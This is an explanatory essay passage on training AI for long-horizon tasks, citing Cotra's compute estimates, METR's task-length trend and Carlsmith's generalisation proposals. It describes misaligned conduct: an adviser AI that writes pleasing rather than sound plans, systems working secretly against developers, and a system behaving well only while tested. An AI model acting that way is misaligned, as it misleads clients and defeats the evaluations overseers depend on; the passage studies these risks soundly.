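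In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her estimates grew in proportion to how long a model had to run, on average, before feedback showed whether a change had improved it. A year has about 32 million seconds, so by her method, a model that needed a year per data point would take about 32 million times as much computing power to train as one that needed a second, if both needed the same number of data points.

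Developers have since found a cheaper way to improve performance on longer tasks. They train models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers computers can check quickly. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the best agent at the time succeeded half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about 50 minutes. The length of tasks that the best agents could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and newer agents can complete much longer ones.

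These figures measure how long a task would take a person. A computer may finish it much sooner and can usually test the result immediately, so even a task that takes a person a week can provide feedback the same day. An adviser can't get feedback on a year of business that quickly.

Carlsmith expects that developers may automate work they can't evaluate well by first training AI on tasks with clear measures of success until the skills carry over. He warns that this may require more powerful and general systems, which could be more likely to work secretly against their developers.

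Even if the skills carry over, the system may not use them to pursue good long-term results. Suppose one adviser aims to increase its clients' profits, and another aims to please clients by the end of the week. In training, both get tasks whose results clients can check within a week, such as correcting a spreadsheet or finding a cheaper supplier. Both learn to do this work well, because it serves either aim. If a client later asks for a three-year plan, the first adviser might recommend an unpopular spending cut, while the second uses equal skill to write a plan the client will enjoy reading.

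Training gives developers some reason to expect the second kind. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that training drifts towards whatever signals are frequent and available, such as engagement or apparent helpfulness. Signals of long-term well-being are neither, so models become very good at earning immediate rewards while nothing in training represents the goal people care about.

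Developers could test for the difference directly. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of one level of difficulty and testing it on the next level, as evidence about problems too hard for anyone to check. The small-business company could similarly train an adviser on results that arrive within a month, then test whether its advice also improves profits after three months and after a year. Such a test needs far fewer outcomes than training does. But Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence fails if a system deliberately behaves well during the tests, and an adviser trying only to pass could give good advice for exactly a year.
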